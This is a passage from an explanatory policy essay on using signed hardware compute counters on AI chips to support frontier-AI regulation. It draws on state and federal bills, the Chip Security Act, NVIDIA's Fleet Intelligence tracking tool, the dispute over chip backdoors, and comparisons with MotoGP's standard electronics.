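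California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish certain safety information if they train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million have further duties. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, uses the same threshold of operations.

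None of these laws requires the hardware to measure the compute. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a company estimate its total from the hardware it used or from the model's design, with an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer that used 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a run could therefore estimate it at 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold but within the permitted error.

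Signed counts could be useful here before any law made them compulsory. The Commission could tell developers that it would normally accept a total backed by attested readings from the chips and would ask more questions about any other total. Developers could still choose their method, as they can now.

In the United States, three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

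- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

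Evaluators who worked inside a company could examine its training logs, which would give them some of the information that a counter provides. But the company keeps those logs itself, so a signed reading from the chips would help the evaluators check them. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also share a department with the officials who run export controls, the area where Congress is closest to requiring some kind of reporting about chips.

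### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. It would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to check whether the chips have gone to a forbidden destination, such as China. It does not cover how much the chips compute.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had approved the bill on 26 March. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other restrictions on chip technology for China. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced that plan in July.

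By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Senator Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed and that the final text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

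#### What the bill requires

The bill has become looser since its introduction. A version from August 2025, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), required a security mechanism "that permits location verification". The text that the committee approved in March 2026 defines the mechanism broadly enough to include periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a reader without legal training, quotes that text at length and compares its deadlines with those of the original bill:

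| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up reporting when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

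If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic requirement might not start until December 2027. The stronger mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030, and the Commerce Department could decide not to require them at all.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler would have time to prepare. MotoGP's parc fermé checks do not give teams that time.

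The bill has two gaps as a basis for compute reporting. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it misses those in American data centres. It also requires information about diversion, which a customer could supply in full without revealing how much compute it had used. The bill might still produce things that a compute counter would need, such as a reliable identity for each chip and a duty to report tampering. The March text would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

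#### Whether the industry can comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

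Two weeks later, on 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its own similar tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau can use the results in audits. Bloomberg described the wider programme as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Chief executive Jensen Huang was about to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China.

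The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a respectable number for a product introduced in 2025 but equal to only 2.5 per cent of the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' estimate of the cost of replacing that model. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell most countries apart, but not neighbouring data centres.

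A chip maker with enough market power, such as NVIDIA, can impose reporting through its contracts without a new law, much as Dorna could impose a standard control unit through MotoGP's conditions of entry. But it can change or drop the requirement when its interests change, and it would be a poor judge of whether its own chips report accurately.

### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its products had backdoors.

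NVIDIA used the same concern against American proposals. In a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in means of controlling a chip from outside would also be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for the authorities to read messages, and researchers found flaws in it.

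This argument is strongest against a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. An attacker who took control of the switch could shut down a data centre. A counter, like MotoGP's datalogger, only has to report, so its designers could leave out any command that could stop the chip.

That does not remove the risk entirely. The counter would still need firmware, a signing key and a way to send its report. Any of these could contain a flaw, which is a good reason to keep the counter small.

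Supporters of on-chip mechanisms also propose letting everyone inspect the design. The FlexHEG proposal, for example, calls for a fully open-source system that the parties could audit. NVIDIA has taken a modest step in this direction with its Fleet Intelligence software. In December 2025, the company said that customers could choose whether to install the software, that it could read data but not control the chips, and that NVIDIA would publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines.

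Open code lets governments check whether the published program does anything secret. It gives them less assurance that the chip contains nothing hidden, because a buyer cannot easily confirm that billions of transistors match a published design. States that cannot agree on an auditor have the most use for on-chip checks, but they would also be the least willing to trust one another's chips. They would probably want to take apart a random sample of chips and perhaps watch some of the manufacturing.

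This problem is easier to handle in MotoGP. Cecchinelli planned to let participants, but not the public, read the common source code. A manufacturer that finds something wrong can raise it with officials it meets at every race. Chinese regulators have no comparable relationship with NVIDIA or the US Commerce Department.

Losing Chinese customers would also matter less to NVIDIA than it once did. According to Faisal, the company has told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Buyers in other countries, who still provide a lot of NVIDIA's business, may have their own worries about an American reporting device.

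### Rival chips and chips already in use

MotoGP had to standardise only one unit from one supplier, whereas AI developers can choose among several families of chip. AMD sells GPUs that compete with NVIDIA's, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and cloud customers. Huawei makes its Ascend chips in China. If only NVIDIA's chips had counters, a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could train on another company's chips.

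A US law could cover most of these companies, because NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American. But it would have to apply to chips that a company designs and uses itself. Google may never export or sell a particular TPU, so a rule that applied only at export or sale would miss it. The law would also need to define an operation the same way for very different chip designs, or a developer could reduce its reported total by changing its chips.

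Huawei would not have to comply unless China adopted a similar rule. The MATCH Act, another bill that Congress may attach to the defence bill, could limit how many rival chips China can make. According to Faisal, it would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. There would then be fewer chips without counters outside American control, but China would have one more reason to refuse to cooperate on reporting.

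MotoGP could bar motorcycles with other ECUs, but no government is likely to order companies to switch off millions of existing chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A hardware counter would have to be built into new models, and by Petrie and Aarne's estimates, older chips could then take roughly four to eight years to stop being useful for advanced training.

Software can cover part of that gap. Fleet Intelligence already works on GPUs that customers have installed, and a compute report could start the same way, though its readings would be easier to falsify than those from a protected counter. The rule could then require protected counters in every chip sold after a certain date. MotoGP gave its manufacturers almost two years' notice of the common software. Chip designers would need more, because they might finish designing their next chip before legislators agree on what it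 should count.

### Rewards for adopting a counter

An easier export licence is the nearest equivalent to the extra fuel allowed in MotoGP's Open category. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) made this offer fairly openly in its findings, which suggested that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners.

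The US government has already made reporting a condition of chip exports. In November 2025, it approved the export of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). A future licence could also require signed compute totals, which would give buyers who wanted the chips badly enough a reason to ask NVIDIA for an on-chip counter.

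NVIDIA also offers a commercial reward. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia must join Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. The tool has followed much the same path as the MotoGP software. NVIDIA first offered it as an option, then attached a benefit to it, and later announced that a group of customers would have to use it.

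A larger shipment of chips, offered as a reward, gives the recipient more computing power, which export controls are supposed to limit. MotoGP's fuel reward had no similar drawback, because four more litres did not make a motorcycle's recorder any less useful. A government would have to decide how much additional risk to accept in return for better information. It could reduce the allowance after a violation, much as MotoGP reduced Ducati's fuel allowance after good results.

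A developer that trains in the United States with American chips needs no export licence, so the incentive to use counters would have to come from the reporting rule itself. The rule could have developers without counters report their compute by the crudest method, as if every chip had run at full speed. Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed California's threshold by that method, but attested counters would have put it well below, so Meta would have had a good reason to want them.

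This would resemble the 2014 bargain, since developers could keep their own arrangements but on worse terms. It would also have the same weakness, because a company whose training run used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> useful FLOP would be above the threshold with or without a counter and would gain nothing by installing one. Rewards could get counters into use and reveal their faults early, but the largest developers would probably adopt them only if the law made them compulsory by a set date, as Honda and Yamaha gave up their own software only when the rules required it.
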